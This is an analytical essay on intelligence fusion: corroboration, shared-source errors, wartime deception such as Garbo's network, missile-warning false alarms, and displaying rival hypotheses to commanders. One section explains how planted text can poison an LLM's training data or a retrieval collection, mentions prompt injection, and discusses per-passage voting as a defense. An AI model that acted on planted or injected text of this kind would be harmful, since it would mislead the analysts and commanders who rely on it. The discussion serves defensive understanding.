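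*State Estimation* (2026) calls the method's estimates pessimistic because the method can't use independent information in the data. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) found its error bound "very conservative" in a numerical example. Researchers are now trying to recover some of the lost precision. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes fusion with unknown correlations as a mature subject and fusion with partially known correlations as an active one.

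One approach splits each estimate's error into a part that may be shared and a part known to be independent. If two estimates each have an error variance of 1, of which 0.6 may be shared, combining them reduces the variance to 0.8. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) also uses correlation that comes from a known cause, such as unpredictable changes in an object's motion that affect every tracker following it.

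Written reports have no variances, but analysts can apply the same caution to them. If the staff suspect that two hospital reports have one origin, they can halve each report's weight by taking the square root of its likelihood. For an attack, √0.7 × √0.7 = 0.7, so the two reports together count as one and the probability of an attack stays at 25%.

### Satellites and radar in missile warning

Missile warning is a well-documented example of separate collection. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor soon after launch, and radars detect the missile itself minutes later. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this "dual phenomenology" and describe it as an important cross-check on ambiguous data.

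Something that triggers a false alarm in one type of sensor often won't trigger one in another. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon reported a rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile, but a falling rocket body has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported sunlight on high clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, waited for corroborating evidence, and none arrived.

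One of the best-known American false alarms began in data processing rather than in the sensors. On November 9, 1979, a simulated mass attack appeared on the live display at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles, while the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Some sensor data also went directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. Officers there noticed discrepancies within a minute, and a conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes.

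The cross-check didn't prevent every reaction. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, and that the president's airborne command post took off without him.

On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip inserted the digit 2 at random into NORAD's messages to other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to test the lines, and they had the format of a real attack report but with zeros for the number of missiles. SAC's screen showed two missiles and then more, and its duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Hart and Goldwater say all the command posts recognized the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the sequence made no sense, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

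In both cases, a direct feed from one working sensor could have exposed the error. Using sensors that rely on different physics protects against sensing errors, while processing their data separately protects against errors made afterwards. SAC had both protections for submarine-launched missiles, because the satellites and the radar designed to detect those missiles fed all four main command posts directly. Data from the other sensors, including the radars that would first detect Soviet intercontinental missiles, reached SAC only through NORAD.

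After the June alerts, SAC told its duty officer to compare the direct data with NORAD's under most conditions before alerting the crews. NORAD also added a display of its own outgoing messages, which it had not been able to see before.

Confirming a launch doesn't establish its purpose. In March 1980, the possible landing area of a Soviet training missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive, the threat conference ended five minutes later, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

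Modern warning systems still have shared sources of error. Hayes notes that strategic warning and warning for regional commanders use the same satellites and ground infrastructure, so one fault could affect both. *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025) quotes the developer of new processing software as saying it uses AI "throughout the stack". The software may detect fainter launches, but if all the satellites' data pass through it, adding more satellites won't protect against its errors.

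### The costs of keeping channels apart

For the brigade, one channel could use satellite images, with its own image-recognition software and archive. Another could use intercepts, with a different translation program and search index. Each would also search for signs of an exercise and a feint, and record its probabilities before receiving the other's. An analyst would then combine the two and check the provenance graph for shared sources.

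The first drawback of separate pipelines is their cost. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space* reports that a new satellite network to complement existing missile warning will cost nearly $35 billion through fiscal 2029. Relying on someone else's system has risks too. Báo Mới's *Châu Âu bất lực, Ukraine phụ thuộc hoàn toàn vào hệ thống* reports that in October 2026, after Ukraine said its warnings of Russian missiles had been interrupted, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed a software error. The Vietnamese news site also says Europe would need at least ten years to build an independent network of infrared satellites. A second translation program or search index for written reports would cost far less.

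Separate processing also creates disagreements unrelated to what the enemy is doing. In 1985, GAO, the congressional auditor, reported that one of the warning system's problems was that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. Staff have to find out whether a disagreement comes from the evidence or the software, which takes time they may not have.

Separation can also hide useful connections. Like the AIDA system that handled each document separately, a channel that sees only intercepts can't connect the open radio traffic with the empty tents. Combining the reports after each channel has recorded its judgment recovers the connection without letting the first judgments influence each other.

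The hardest conflict is with need-to-know rules, which restrict secrets to people who need them for their work. These rules help keep channels apart, but a complete provenance graph could show an analyst the identity of an agent she is not cleared to know about. An agency could replace each source's name with a code, so that software can match reports from the same source without revealing who or what it is. But a matching code can still reveal, for instance, that an ally's best source also works for the agency. A small cleared office could instead hold the full graph and tell analysts only which reports to count as one.

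## Corroboration against deception aimed at one pipeline

A copied report or a faulty chip misleads a staff by accident, but a deceiver chooses the error to fit what the target is ready to believe. If a headquarters runs all its evidence through one fusion pipeline, the enemy needs to model only that pipeline to plan a deception.

Suppose the brigade near the border is feinting, and its commander has obtained the other side's Bayesian table. He sees that a forward hospital is their strongest sign of an attack and that open radio traffic points toward a feint, so he moves a hospital forward and orders radio silence. In the table, quiet radios have a likelihood of 0.4 under an exercise, 0.8 under an attack and 0.2 under a feint. The other side's staff do the arithmetic correctly and now calculate a 76% chance of an attack, 16% for an exercise and 8% for a feint.

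If the pipeline runs on a commercial LLM, the enemy may not need to steal the likelihood table, because he can buy access to the same model and test which stories it rates as plausible. A second pipeline with different sources and likelihoods makes deception harder, because the same story then has to fool both.

### Twenty-seven agents in one office

In the British deception before the Normandy landings, many apparently separate sources had one origin. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard code-named Garbo by the British, persuaded German intelligence to take him on as a spy, then worked for Britain. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes how he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow, a talkative American sergeant and a Welsh nationalist in Swansea. According to The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations*, the imaginary agents supposedly reported from the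 United Kingdom, North Africa and Canada. Pujol and Harris wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words each, and exchanged over 500 radio messages with Madrid between January 1944 and the landings.

The Allies wanted the Germans to expect the main invasion in the Pas de Calais rather than Normandy. Garbo's network therefore reported on an army group in southeast England, supposedly under General Patton, with 11 divisions that did not exist. MI5 used its other double agents to support the story. On June 9, three days after the landings, Garbo reported that Normandy was a diversion. MI5 says the Germans kept 21 divisions in the Pas de Calais through July and August, waiting for the real attack. But MI5 is describing its own success, and Hitler already thought Calais was the most likely landing place, so some of those divisions might have stayed without Garbo.

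Garbo was credible partly because some of his reports were true. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, he reported that a convoy in Mediterranean camouflage had left the Clyde. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 timed it to arrive too late to be useful. His German controllers called his last reports "magnificent". Software that rates sources on past accuracy would have raised his score too.

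The Germans also had few independent agents to compare him with. In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, Masterman (1972) claims that the British "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". The foreword adds that intercepted messages showed the British how the Germans judged the reports they received, and so whether a story was working. A provenance graph like the one in the previous section would not have exposed the network, because the Germans would have traced the reports to 27 apparently different people.

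### When agreement favors deception

A second source helps against a deceiver only if he would have had to control it too. The likelihood ratio for deception makes this precise:

ratio = P(these reports | deception) ÷ P(these reports | truth)

A ratio above 1 favors deception, and a ratio below 1 favors truth.

Suppose several sources report that the brigade is about to attack, and leave the exercise aside for simplicity. If the attack is real, each source has a 70% chance of reporting it, because honest sources miss things. If the enemy is feinting, a source he controls reports an attack 95% of the time, and a source he doesn't control wrongly reports one 10% of the time. In each case the sources' reports are independent of one another. The staff start with a 10% probability of deception.

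| Sources that all report an attack | Likelihood ratio | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 that the enemy would control | 1.4 | 13% |
| 5 that the enemy would control | 4.6 | 34% |
| 10 that the enemy would control | 21 | 70% |
| 5 that he would control and 1 that he would not | 0.66 | 7% |

Each additional agreeing source that a deceiver could control makes deception more likely, because sources agree more reliably when a deceiver feeds them than when the report is true. If five such sources agree, corroboration from a sixth that the deceiver cannot control reverses their effect.

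Staff seldom know which sources the enemy controls. If a deceiver would control a given source with probability k, then under deception that source reports an attack with probability 0.95k + 0.1(1 − k), which exceeds 0.7 when k is above about 0.71. Agreement from a source the enemy might control therefore still helps a little, but agreement from one he would probably control is worthless or even counts against a real attack.

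These results depend on honest sources sometimes missing a real attack. If an attack were so obvious that every source would report it, full agreement would not be a sign of deception. But written reports about intent rarely all agree, so when they do, staff should ask why.

### Why suspicion is not enough

People tend to do the opposite. Heuer (1981) reviewed psychological experiments in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* and found that people are more confident in a small, consistent body of evidence than in a larger one with some contradictions. He thought this supported the deceivers' maxim of controlling as many channels as possible. He also thought it far easier to reinforce what a target already believes than to change it, because the target will explain away whatever doesn't fit. For example, the British once tried to make the Germans distrust one British double agent so that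 the others would look better, but the Germans refused to believe he was disloyal.

Heuer compared this with Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception worked in 91% of the cases where someone tried it, and 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. The victims had at least some warning every time. The general success rate is probably lower than 91%, since deceptions that fail early may leave historians little to study.

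Heuer doubted that more collection or more vigilance would solve the problem. Extra information usually made analysts more confident but not more accurate. A suspicious analyst starts to doubt all her evidence and falls back on her preconceptions, so she is likely to reject reports that contradict them. If she already expects an attack, she will dismiss the empty tents as a trick and accept the evidence of surgeons.

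He also found that impressions outlast the evidence for them. An officer who learns that an agent was under enemy control may still believe what the agent told him. Software with a complete provenance graph can avoid this by deleting every report from that agent and recalculating, provided that it also regenerates the summaries that used them. Analysts who read the original summaries will find it harder to discard the impressions they formed.

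Heuer recommended that analysts test several hypotheses, some involving deception and some not, and ask what they should be seeing if each were true. For very complex questions, he suggested a separate counterdeception staff. He called his proposals suggestive and had not tested them.

### Adding deception to the matrix

Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, tried to turn this advice into software. They worried that the ordinary ACH matrix could make analysts easier to deceive, because analysts may judge how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence without asking how often the same evidence appears when the hypothesis is false. Their version asks for both likelihoods and ranks evidence by

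P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)

The likelihood of seeing the forward hospital is 0.7 under an attack and 0.15 under the alternatives, which is the average for an exercise and a feint weighted by their priors. The ratio is about 4.7. But the staff should also consider that the enemy may have put the hospital there for them to see. If a feinting enemy would almost certainly move a hospital forward, the likelihood under a feint rises from 0.3 to 0.95, and the ratio falls by more than half, to 2.2.

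A careful analyst using Heuer's matrix would rate the hospital against all three hypotheses anyway, so the criticism applies mainly when nobody has listed deception as a hypothesis. Stech and Elsässer's software also sorts possible observations into those a deceiver would have to hide, those he might fake, and those that don't help distinguish between the hypotheses. Collectors can then concentrate on what he has to hide.

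The paper also distinguishes local from global deception. An agent who invents a report for money, or a sensor blinded by fog, produces a local error. Global deception is planned and has to affect many events and several kinds of collection consistently. One false report may look the same in either case, so analysts need to compare reports over time and across sensors.

Stech and Elsässer illustrated the method with the Battle of Midway in 1942, when American carriers ambushed a Japanese fleet that expected to surprise them. Before the battle, the Japanese intercepted radio traffic that seemed to come from American carriers in the South Pacific, but nobody had seen a carrier there since May 17. With evidence like this, Stech and Elsässer's model raised the probability of an ambush from 9% to 70% in May and 98% by June 3.

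The replay does not test the method, because Stech and Elsässer chose the probabilities themselves, knowing how the battle ended. When they simply counted the evidence for and against each hypothesis, neither Heuer's method nor theirs clearly favored an ambush. There were ten items for an ambush and seven against under Heuer's method, and nine for and seven against under theirs.

Their more useful suggestion comes from R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer, who advised forcing the enemy to reveal something. If the Japanese had feigned an attack in the Coral Sea, real carriers nearby would probably have had to respond, which radio operators imitating carriers could not have done. Such a test adds a channel that the deceiver hadn't prepared to control, but it uses fuel and may reveal the tester's own plans.

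### Finding copies by their mistakes

When nobody knows where reports came from, their errors may show which ones are related. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, start from the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two honest sources will often share the right answer, but seldom the same wrong one. The probability that one source copied from the other is

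P(copying) = 1 ÷ (1 + A × T^t × F^f × D^d)

- t, f and d are the numbers of items on which the two sources share a true value, share a false value, or differ.
- A = (1 − α) ÷ α, where α is the probability of copying before anyone compares the sources.
- T = (1 − ε) ÷ (1 − ε + cε), where ε is the error rate and c is the share of its values that a copier copies.
- F = ε ÷ (cn + ε − cε), where n is the number of possible false values.
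- D = 1 ÷ (1 − c).

Suppose the prior probability of copying between two sources is 0.2 (α), each source's error rate is 0.2 (ε), a copier copies each value with probability 0.8 (c), and each fact has 100 possible false values (n). The two sources each report the same ten facts, agreeing on eight and differing on two. If all eight shared values are true, the probability of copying is about 4%. If two of the eight are false, it is over 99.9%.

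The result depends heavily on n. With only two possible wrong answers to each question, the same two shared errors give a probability of 67%. The method should therefore work much better on details, such as a misspelled commander's name or a wrong vehicle number, than on conclusions like "attack" or "exercise".

The software starts with an estimate of which values are true, uses shared errors to find likely copiers, reduces their votes, and repeats the process until the answers settle. Suppose three sources give the same value and each pair has a 40% probability of copying. With c at 0.8, the first source gets 1 vote, the second 0.68 and the third 0.46, for a total of about 2.1 instead of 3.

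Dong and colleagues tested ways of discounting copied sources on lists of book authors from 877 online bookstores, checking the results for 100 books against their covers. A plain majority vote was right for 71% of the books. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, and also weighting stores by accuracy and allowing for similar spellings raised it to 89%. In one simulation, weighting sources by accuracy without looking for copies did worse than a plain vote. The copies agreed with one another, so the software rated them as accurate and gave them more weight. An agency that rates its sources by how often others confirm them could make the same mistake.

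They also simulated deliberate falsifiers working against 25 other sources. Even 1,000 crude falsifiers, which copied everything from one another, could not change a single true value. Six could change one if they copied only half of their other values. Four were enough if they copied 80% of the values of a source that was otherwise perfectly accurate. Those four could change only one value, and changing five took more than 700 falsifiers.

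That offers little protection against a deception like Garbo's, which had to mislead the Germans mainly about where the invasion would come. His invented agents also reported different things from different places, mixed with plenty of truth, so they would have looked much more like the successful falsifiers than the crude ones. Copy detection removes lazy repetition well and can make a large campaign of lies harder to run, but it can't establish that a handful of varied sources are independent.

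### Planted text in AI pipelines

Pujol and Harris wrote about 630,000 words of letters and had to keep all their characters' lives consistent. An LLM could draft that much in hours, so inventing a network of witnesses now takes much less work. Such text can reach an intelligence pipeline in several ways.

An attacker can plant deceptive material where developers gather training data. The model may then learn a false association, for instance that a certain unit's exercises always precede an attack. The error is hard to trace because the model won't have a document to cite and the reports it is reading may all be genuine. Every copy of the model has the same fault, and models from two vendors may share it if both trained on the same web pages.

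A second target is the collection that a model searches before it answers, in a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model reads only the passages that the search ranks highest, so a little planted text can matter. Six false reports in a collection of a million are 0.0006% of the total, but if all six rank in the top ten for a question about the brigade, they make up 60% of what the model reads. A routine accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the system could still answer every other question correctly.

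Websites written mainly for chatbots can influence them by entering their training data or by appearing in a live search. Twenty sites with different names and designs may have one author. Obscure subjects are particularly exposed because few honest pages compete for the top search results. There may be almost no independent reporting on one brigade's training schedule, for example, while a presidential election gets a great deal.

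### Answering from each source before combining

One defense against a corrupted collection is to have the model answer from each source separately:

1. The search returns, say, ten passages.
2. The model answers the question from each passage alone, without seeing the other nine.
3. A fixed rule combines the answers, for example by counting them.

If the model reads all ten passages together, a false claim in one passage that the others are out of date can change how the model interprets them. If it reads them separately, that passage can affect only one answer. If four genuine passages give the correct answer and one planted passage gives a false one, the correct answer wins the vote four to one.

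The protection disappears when planted passages outnumber the genuine ones that address the question. In the earlier example, six false reports would still outvote four true ones. The margin may be much smaller than it looks, since many genuine passages don't address the question. If only three of the ten give correct information about the hospital, three planted passages are enough for a tie. Counting one vote per known origin instead of one per passage helps against copies, but not if the attacker has invented the origins too.

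*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines retrieved passages with a certified upper limit on how far poisoned ones can shift the meaning. No such method can recover the truth if everything the search returns is false, so any guarantee depends on its assumption about how much the attacker controls. *PRA-RAG* mainly addresses false content, but a fusion system also has to handle prompt injection, in which a text contains instructions for the model to follow.

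The paper's stated goal is to minimize the attack success rate while keeping accuracy above a minimum the user chooses. The accuracy minimum is necessary because a system that refused every question would never give the attacker's answer. An intelligence agency should set a separate minimum for questions where the correct reading has little support. Otherwise, a system could meet the minimum by doing well on easy questions while discarding the few reports that point to a feint.

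Separate answers have other drawbacks. Ten passages need ten runs of the model, and none of those runs can connect clues from different reports. If a further run reads all the passages together and contradicts most of the separate answers, an analyst should look for the passage responsible, which may be a planted text or the report that explains all the others. A fault in the model's training can also affect all ten answers.

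### The lone true report

Requiring corroboration can suppress the only source that is right. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed war plans reached the enemy before an attack. The enemy believed all five of the fake plans but rejected four of the five genuine ones as deceptions. Heuer cites a later case, in November 1977, when Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was probably a cover for an Egyptian attack.

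To calculate the drawback, suppose two independent channels each have a 30% chance of detecting a feint and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there.

| | When there is a feint | When there is no feint |
|---|---|---|
| At least one channel reports a feint | 51% | 9.75% |
| Both channels report a feint | 9% | 0.25% |

A rule that requires both channels nearly eliminates false reports, but it also suppresses more than four-fifths of the true ones. If 20% of such movements are feints, a report from only one channel is right slightly more than half the time, so deleting it would be a serious mistake.

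Accepting an uncorroborated report without question would also be a mistake, as the Curveball fabrication showed. Heuer noted that people tend to treat an uncertain report as either wholly reliable or worthless. Software can instead keep the report at its estimated weight, mark it as uncorroborated, and show it next to the reading it contradicts. Staff would then see the report whether or not it was corroborated, and corroboration would affect only how much confidence they place in it.

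The staff should also apply the same test to the evidence for the favored reading. If they dismiss a lone report of a feint because the enemy could have planted it, they should ask whether he could also have planted the five reports that predict an attack. Anyone who proposes deception should name an observation that would count against it, because almost any evidence can be explained by assuming a clever enough enemy. For the brigade, that observation might be ammunition leaving the depots in the quantities a real attack would need. Collectors could look for it with a sensor the enemy doesn't know about, or at a depot he has no reason to think they are watching.

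## Showing ambiguity and dissent in the commander's picture

Staff can mark a lone report of a feint as uncorroborated, but the commander may never read the report. Commanders often work from a common operational picture, which uses lines to show boundaries, routes and planned movements. It shows each unit as a symbol at its last known position, which leaves little room to show uncertainty.

### How a probability becomes a symbol

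Suppose software gives an aircraft a 55% chance of being hostile, 35% of being neutral and 10% of being friendly. If the display shows only the most likely identity, the aircraft gets the same red diamond as one with a 99% chance of being hostile. Ten such aircraft would appear as ten enemies, although on average only five or six would be hostile.

The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014) builds each symbol from a frame, an icon and additional markings. The frame shows the object's "standard identity", which has seven main values. The Department of Defense (2022) has since replaced this edition, and NATO (2023) publishes its own version.

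| Identity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has evaluated the object yet |
| Unknown | Staff have evaluated it but can't identify it |
| Assumed friend | Probably friendly, judging by its behavior, characteristics or origin |
| Friend | On one's own side |
| Neutral | Neither supporting nor opposing one's own side |
| Suspect | Possibly hostile, judging by its behavior, characteristics or origin |
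| Hostile | An enemy |

There are also labels for special cases, such as "faker" for a friendly unit that plays an enemy in an exercise.

Staff can use "suspect" and "assumed friend" to show some doubt, but neither gives a probability, and all seven values show only whose side the object is on. Nobody doubts which army the brigade near the border belongs to, so it gets the same frame whether it is on exercise (H1), preparing an attack (H2) or feinting (H3). The American standard includes an indicator for feints and dummies, but adding it would present H3 to the commander as true, and leaving it off would suggest that H3 is false.

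Uncertainty about position is similarly hard to show. The standard lets staff draw an area of uncertainty, such as an ellipse, around a symbol, but it doesn't appear to have a marking that means "one of these, but not both". In the crossroads example, one column might be at either of two places ten kilometers apart. An ellipse covering both places would also cover the empty road between them. If the staff draw a symbol at each place, the map shows two columns, which is the rival hypothesis.

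### Ways to show more than one reading

The simplest way to show ambiguity is to alter the icon. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian military, shows 13 icons that blend gradually from hostile to friendly. This takes no extra space, but blending three or more identities would be hard to read. A faded icon also doesn't show the reason for the doubt. The review lists 11 types of uncertainty, including the age of the information, the reliability of its source and disagreement between reports. If the forward hospital's symbol is faint because the report is old, the staff need a new photograph, but if the source is doubtful, they need a different source.

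A number beside the icon is more precise. Gardony and colleagues review research finding that some people understand frequencies, such as 1 in 10, better than percentages. They suggest showing soldiers the uncertainty in an AI system's target labels through hypothetical outcome plots, which display possible outcomes one after another, each in proportion to its probability. With the probabilities from the earlier Bayesian table, 43 of every 100 frames for the brigade would show a feint. However, a commander who glanced at the screen once would see only one outcome, with no sign of the uncertainty.

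Another design could mark each place the column might be with a faint copy of its symbol, and join the copies with a line marked "or". Staff could also have a complete map for each reading, and switch between the maps or view them side by side.

An evidence panel shows why the software or staff favor an identification. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed a fighter was descending toward them, although the ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing. The Navy later started a research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which produced a prototype display listing the evidence for and against a threat assessment and the assumptions behind it. There, "climbing" would have appeared as evidence against an attack, whereas a faded icon would have shown the crew only that the identification was doubtful.

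### The brigade on two displays

When the commander switches between pictures, the vehicle sightings, tents and transmitters stay where sensors found them, and only the interpretation changes. In the attack picture, arrows cross the border to the brigade's expected positions over the next few hours. In the exercise picture, the brigade stays in its training area. In the feint picture, the two vehicle sightings belong to one column driving in a loop, and the arrows start from another force elsewhere on the border. The commander can see at once that a reserve placed to meet the brigade's attack would be in the wrong place if the brigade is feinting.

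The commander might open the attack picture and never look at the other two. The display could therefore start with all three side by side, each labelled with its probability so that equally polished maps don't make the readings look equally likely.

A panel for the same evidence could look like this:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: exercise (32%) | Open radio traffic | Hospital moved forward | Do the units leave when the road closures end? |
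| H2: attack (25%) | Hospital moved forward | Open radio traffic | Is ammunition leaving the depots? |
| H3: feint (43%) | Open radio traffic | Hospital fits an attack better | Does the same column keep reappearing? |

The hospital is the only evidence listed for an attack, so its entry should include a note that nobody has confirmed whether it has surgeons. The panel makes this weakness easy to find, while the maps show its consequences for the reserve better. An officer would probably want both, but the panel is much cheaper to build.

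### What experiments have found

Showing uncertainty graphically can work at least as well as showing it in numbers. In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (Finger and Bisantz, 2002), people identified contacts on a simulated radar screen as hostile or friendly. One group saw icons degraded to show uncertainty, another saw ordinary icons with probabilities, and a third saw degraded icons with probabilities. The group with only degraded icons did better than the other two on some measures and as well on the rest.

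*Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task* (Bisantz, Cao and colleagues, 2011) used a game in which players decided whether to destroy moving objects (missiles, birds or planes) before they reached a city. Some displays showed an object's most likely identity as a solid icon, some used transparency to show how uncertain that identity was, and others used transparency to show the probability that the object was a missile. Players did best when they could switch among all three, and numerical labels made little difference. This is encouraging for switchable displays, but players switched between ways of drawing one probability rather than between rival accounts of events.

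Seeing the probabilities also led players to fire when objects were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles. That may be sensible. If letting a missile through is nine times as bad as destroying a plane, a player should fire whenever the probability of a missile is above 10%.

*Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (Riveiro and colleagues, 2014) found that professionals also became more cautious about threats when shown uncertainty. Twenty-two experienced air traffic operators identified and prioritized targets in an air defense scenario. One group saw uncertain positions as semi-transparent circles, the accuracy of measurements as line thickness, and the quality of each track as a number from 0 to 1. This group needed fewer attempts than the other group to finalize an identification, and assigned higher priorities and more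 "hostile" and "suspect" labels. It took no longer and reported no greater workload.

But the display had no significant effect on correct identifications, false alarms, missed threats or confidence. If the two groups were the same size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller, so it could easily have missed a useful improvement or a harmful rise in false alarms. Riveiro and colleagues think the operators may have assumed the worst when they saw uncertainty, which is dangerous if the aircraft is an airliner. For the brigade, it is unclear what the worst would be, because the commander could lose by ignoring an attack or by responding to a feint.

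In an experiment by John and colleagues that Chung and Wark review, participants played tactical games in which the enemy's position and strength were more or less uncertain. Inexperienced players were more likely to wait when uncertainty was high, but experienced players' decision times did not change. This experiment did not test ways of displaying uncertainty, but a related one with marines did. The marines remembered the direction and distance of the enemy's expected position better when the map showed it with arrows or shaded areas than when they had to work it out.

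The benefit of showing uncertainty also depends on how hard the decision is. In another experiment in the review, people used maps to choose a site for a conservation area or an airport. Showing uncertainty through texture or lighter and darker colors improved the choice of conservation site but made no difference to the harder choice of airport site. It didn't noticeably change how long people took or how confident they felt. Placing a reserve force against an enemy who may be deceiving you is presumably closer in difficulty to choosing the airport site.

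Kirschenbaum, Schunn and Trickett (2014) note that the gains in an earlier submarine-location task and in Finger and Bisantz's radar task came where a spatial display of uncertainty matched a spatial problem. This is another reason for caution about the favorable results. A circle is a natural way to show where a submarine might be, but the gains may not carry over to displays of an enemy's intention, which has no location.

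The most encouraging evidence for commanders comes from outside the military. Dong and Hayes (2012), in *Uncertainty Visualizations*, asked 22 engineering designers to compare alternative designs from their real projects. Without a display of uncertainty, they did not distinguish ambiguous choices from clear ones. With it, they recognized ambiguity better and were more likely to plan how to get clarifying information. A commander who responded the same way would send someone to watch the depots.

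### Words against lines

Readers interpret written probabilities inconsistently, as they do shades of gray. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets charts linking 12 people to an insurgent group. The links used words, darkness or thickness to show how likely each person was to be a member.

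| | Words | Darkness | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the intended probability (1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest estimates of one link | 64 points | 56 points | 53 points |
| Same estimate when the link appeared again | 84% | 63% | 54% |

Words scored higher than thickness on sensitivity and consistency, but their advantage over darkness was not statistically significant. Readers differed widely in every format. The British scale defines "remote chance" as 1% to 5%, but participants' estimates ran from 5% to 65%, with a median of 30%. Their median for "highly unlikely" was 10%, which reverses the intended order of the two phrases.

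The test put the lines at somewhat of a disadvantage because participants had no key, and about a fifth didn't read darker links as more probable. A printed key would fix that and might also improve the estimates. But the results are a good reason to put a number beside a phrase such as "remote chance of a feint".

These experiments mostly concern one uncertain answer, not rival explanations of a whole situation. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* proposes a method for testing whether showing the uncertainty of AI target recognition improves command decisions. Testing rival pictures would require different scenarios, in which the same observations fit several intentions. Half the commanders could see one picture and half could see three. The testers would record where each commander put the reserve, how long the decision took and what further information the commander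 requested.

### Dissent in written assessments

A written assessment has more room for rival explanations than a map does, but it can still put them where few readers look. US National Intelligence Estimates give the agreed judgment of several agencies, and an agency that disagrees can record its own view, traditionally in a footnote.

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons shows how this can fail. The State Department's intelligence bureau called claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but the Senate Intelligence Committee later found that this dissent appeared about 60 pages after the discussion of uranium. Someone who read only that discussion would have missed it. In the brigade's case, if an analyst expects a feint, that dissent should appear in the same paragraph as "attack likely", with the evidence behind it and what a feint would mean for the reserve.

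*After the Intelligence Cycle*, a 2026 essay in The Cipher Brief by writers who are building an intelligence team around AI, proposes a more thorough remedy. According to the essay, finished reports usually omit the alternative hypotheses analysts considered and the biases they weighed in their sources. It recommends saving each of these judgments as structured data, linked to its source and to the people who handled it, so that readers could query the record instead of relying on a fixed report.

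In this design, nobody may revise an old judgment after learning the outcome, so the agency can score it fairly. One method is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. Lower is better. Suppose the staff put an exercise at 32%, an attack at 25% and a feint at 43%, and the brigade attacks:

0.32² + (1 − 0.25)² + 0.43² ≈ 0.85

If they had dropped the attack hypothesis and rescaled the other two to 43% and 57%, the score would have been about 1.51. Unlike the tracking tests described earlier, Brier scoring therefore gives analysts credit for keeping the correct hypothesis even when they rank it last.

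The authors admit that the design won't by itself make analysts more accurate, and that they haven't yet demonstrated it over a long period. They want people to supply the recorded reasoning because a model's account of its own reasoning may not be faithful. That seems wise, but readers would reach the record partly through AI summaries and chat systems tailored to their needs. A commander who asks "When will the brigade attack?" could get an accurate summary of the attack hypothesis and never learn that the record also includes a feint hypothesis. The interface should show the alternatives still under consideration with every answer.

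The magazine's essay on tradecraft reform likewise recommends that dashboards show uncertainty through overlays and pop-ups. It criticizes current US standards for giving very detailed instructions for endnotes but little guidance on visual media. Pop-ups save space but, like footnotes, depend on the reader knowing there is something to open.

### Generated, then buried

In *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, Srivatsan (2026) argues that military AI systems generate unusual scenarios but give them low confidence scores and leave them in annexes or out of briefings. Srivatsan, a retired Indian naval commander, thinks this happened before the 2026 war with Iran. In his account, planning tools produced scenarios in which Iran attacked the Gulf's economic infrastructure, then ranked them below "contained escalation" because Iran had not behaved that way before.

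He asserts this without testing it. Iran's actions may have surprised the planners, but that could have happened whether a system buried the scenario or no system generated it. The mechanism is plausible, though, since some models in the HypoArena tests also failed to carry explanations over from their working notes. People can also bury a dissent without ranking software, as they did in the 2002 estimate.

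A designer could rank scenarios by probability multiplied by the harm of being unprepared. A scenario with a 30% chance and a harm of 2 has an expected harm of 0.6, so it would rank below one with a 1% chance and a harm of 100, which has an expected harm of 1.0. Ranking by probability alone would reverse that order. With this method, however, anyone can push a far-fetched scenario to the top by imagining a large enough disaster. A safer compromise is to order most of the briefing by probability and reserve one place for the alternative that would most change the plan.

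Srivatsan would instead require a "dissent annex". An officer with authority to go outside the normal chain of command would certify that the commander had explicitly considered it. Before the operation, the commander would also name observations that would invalidate the plan's main assumptions. Naming these observations is more useful than certification because it commits her to a test before she has a reason to explain the result away. Certification could easily become routine approval, as Srivatsan says human review did when AI suggested about 42 targets an hour.

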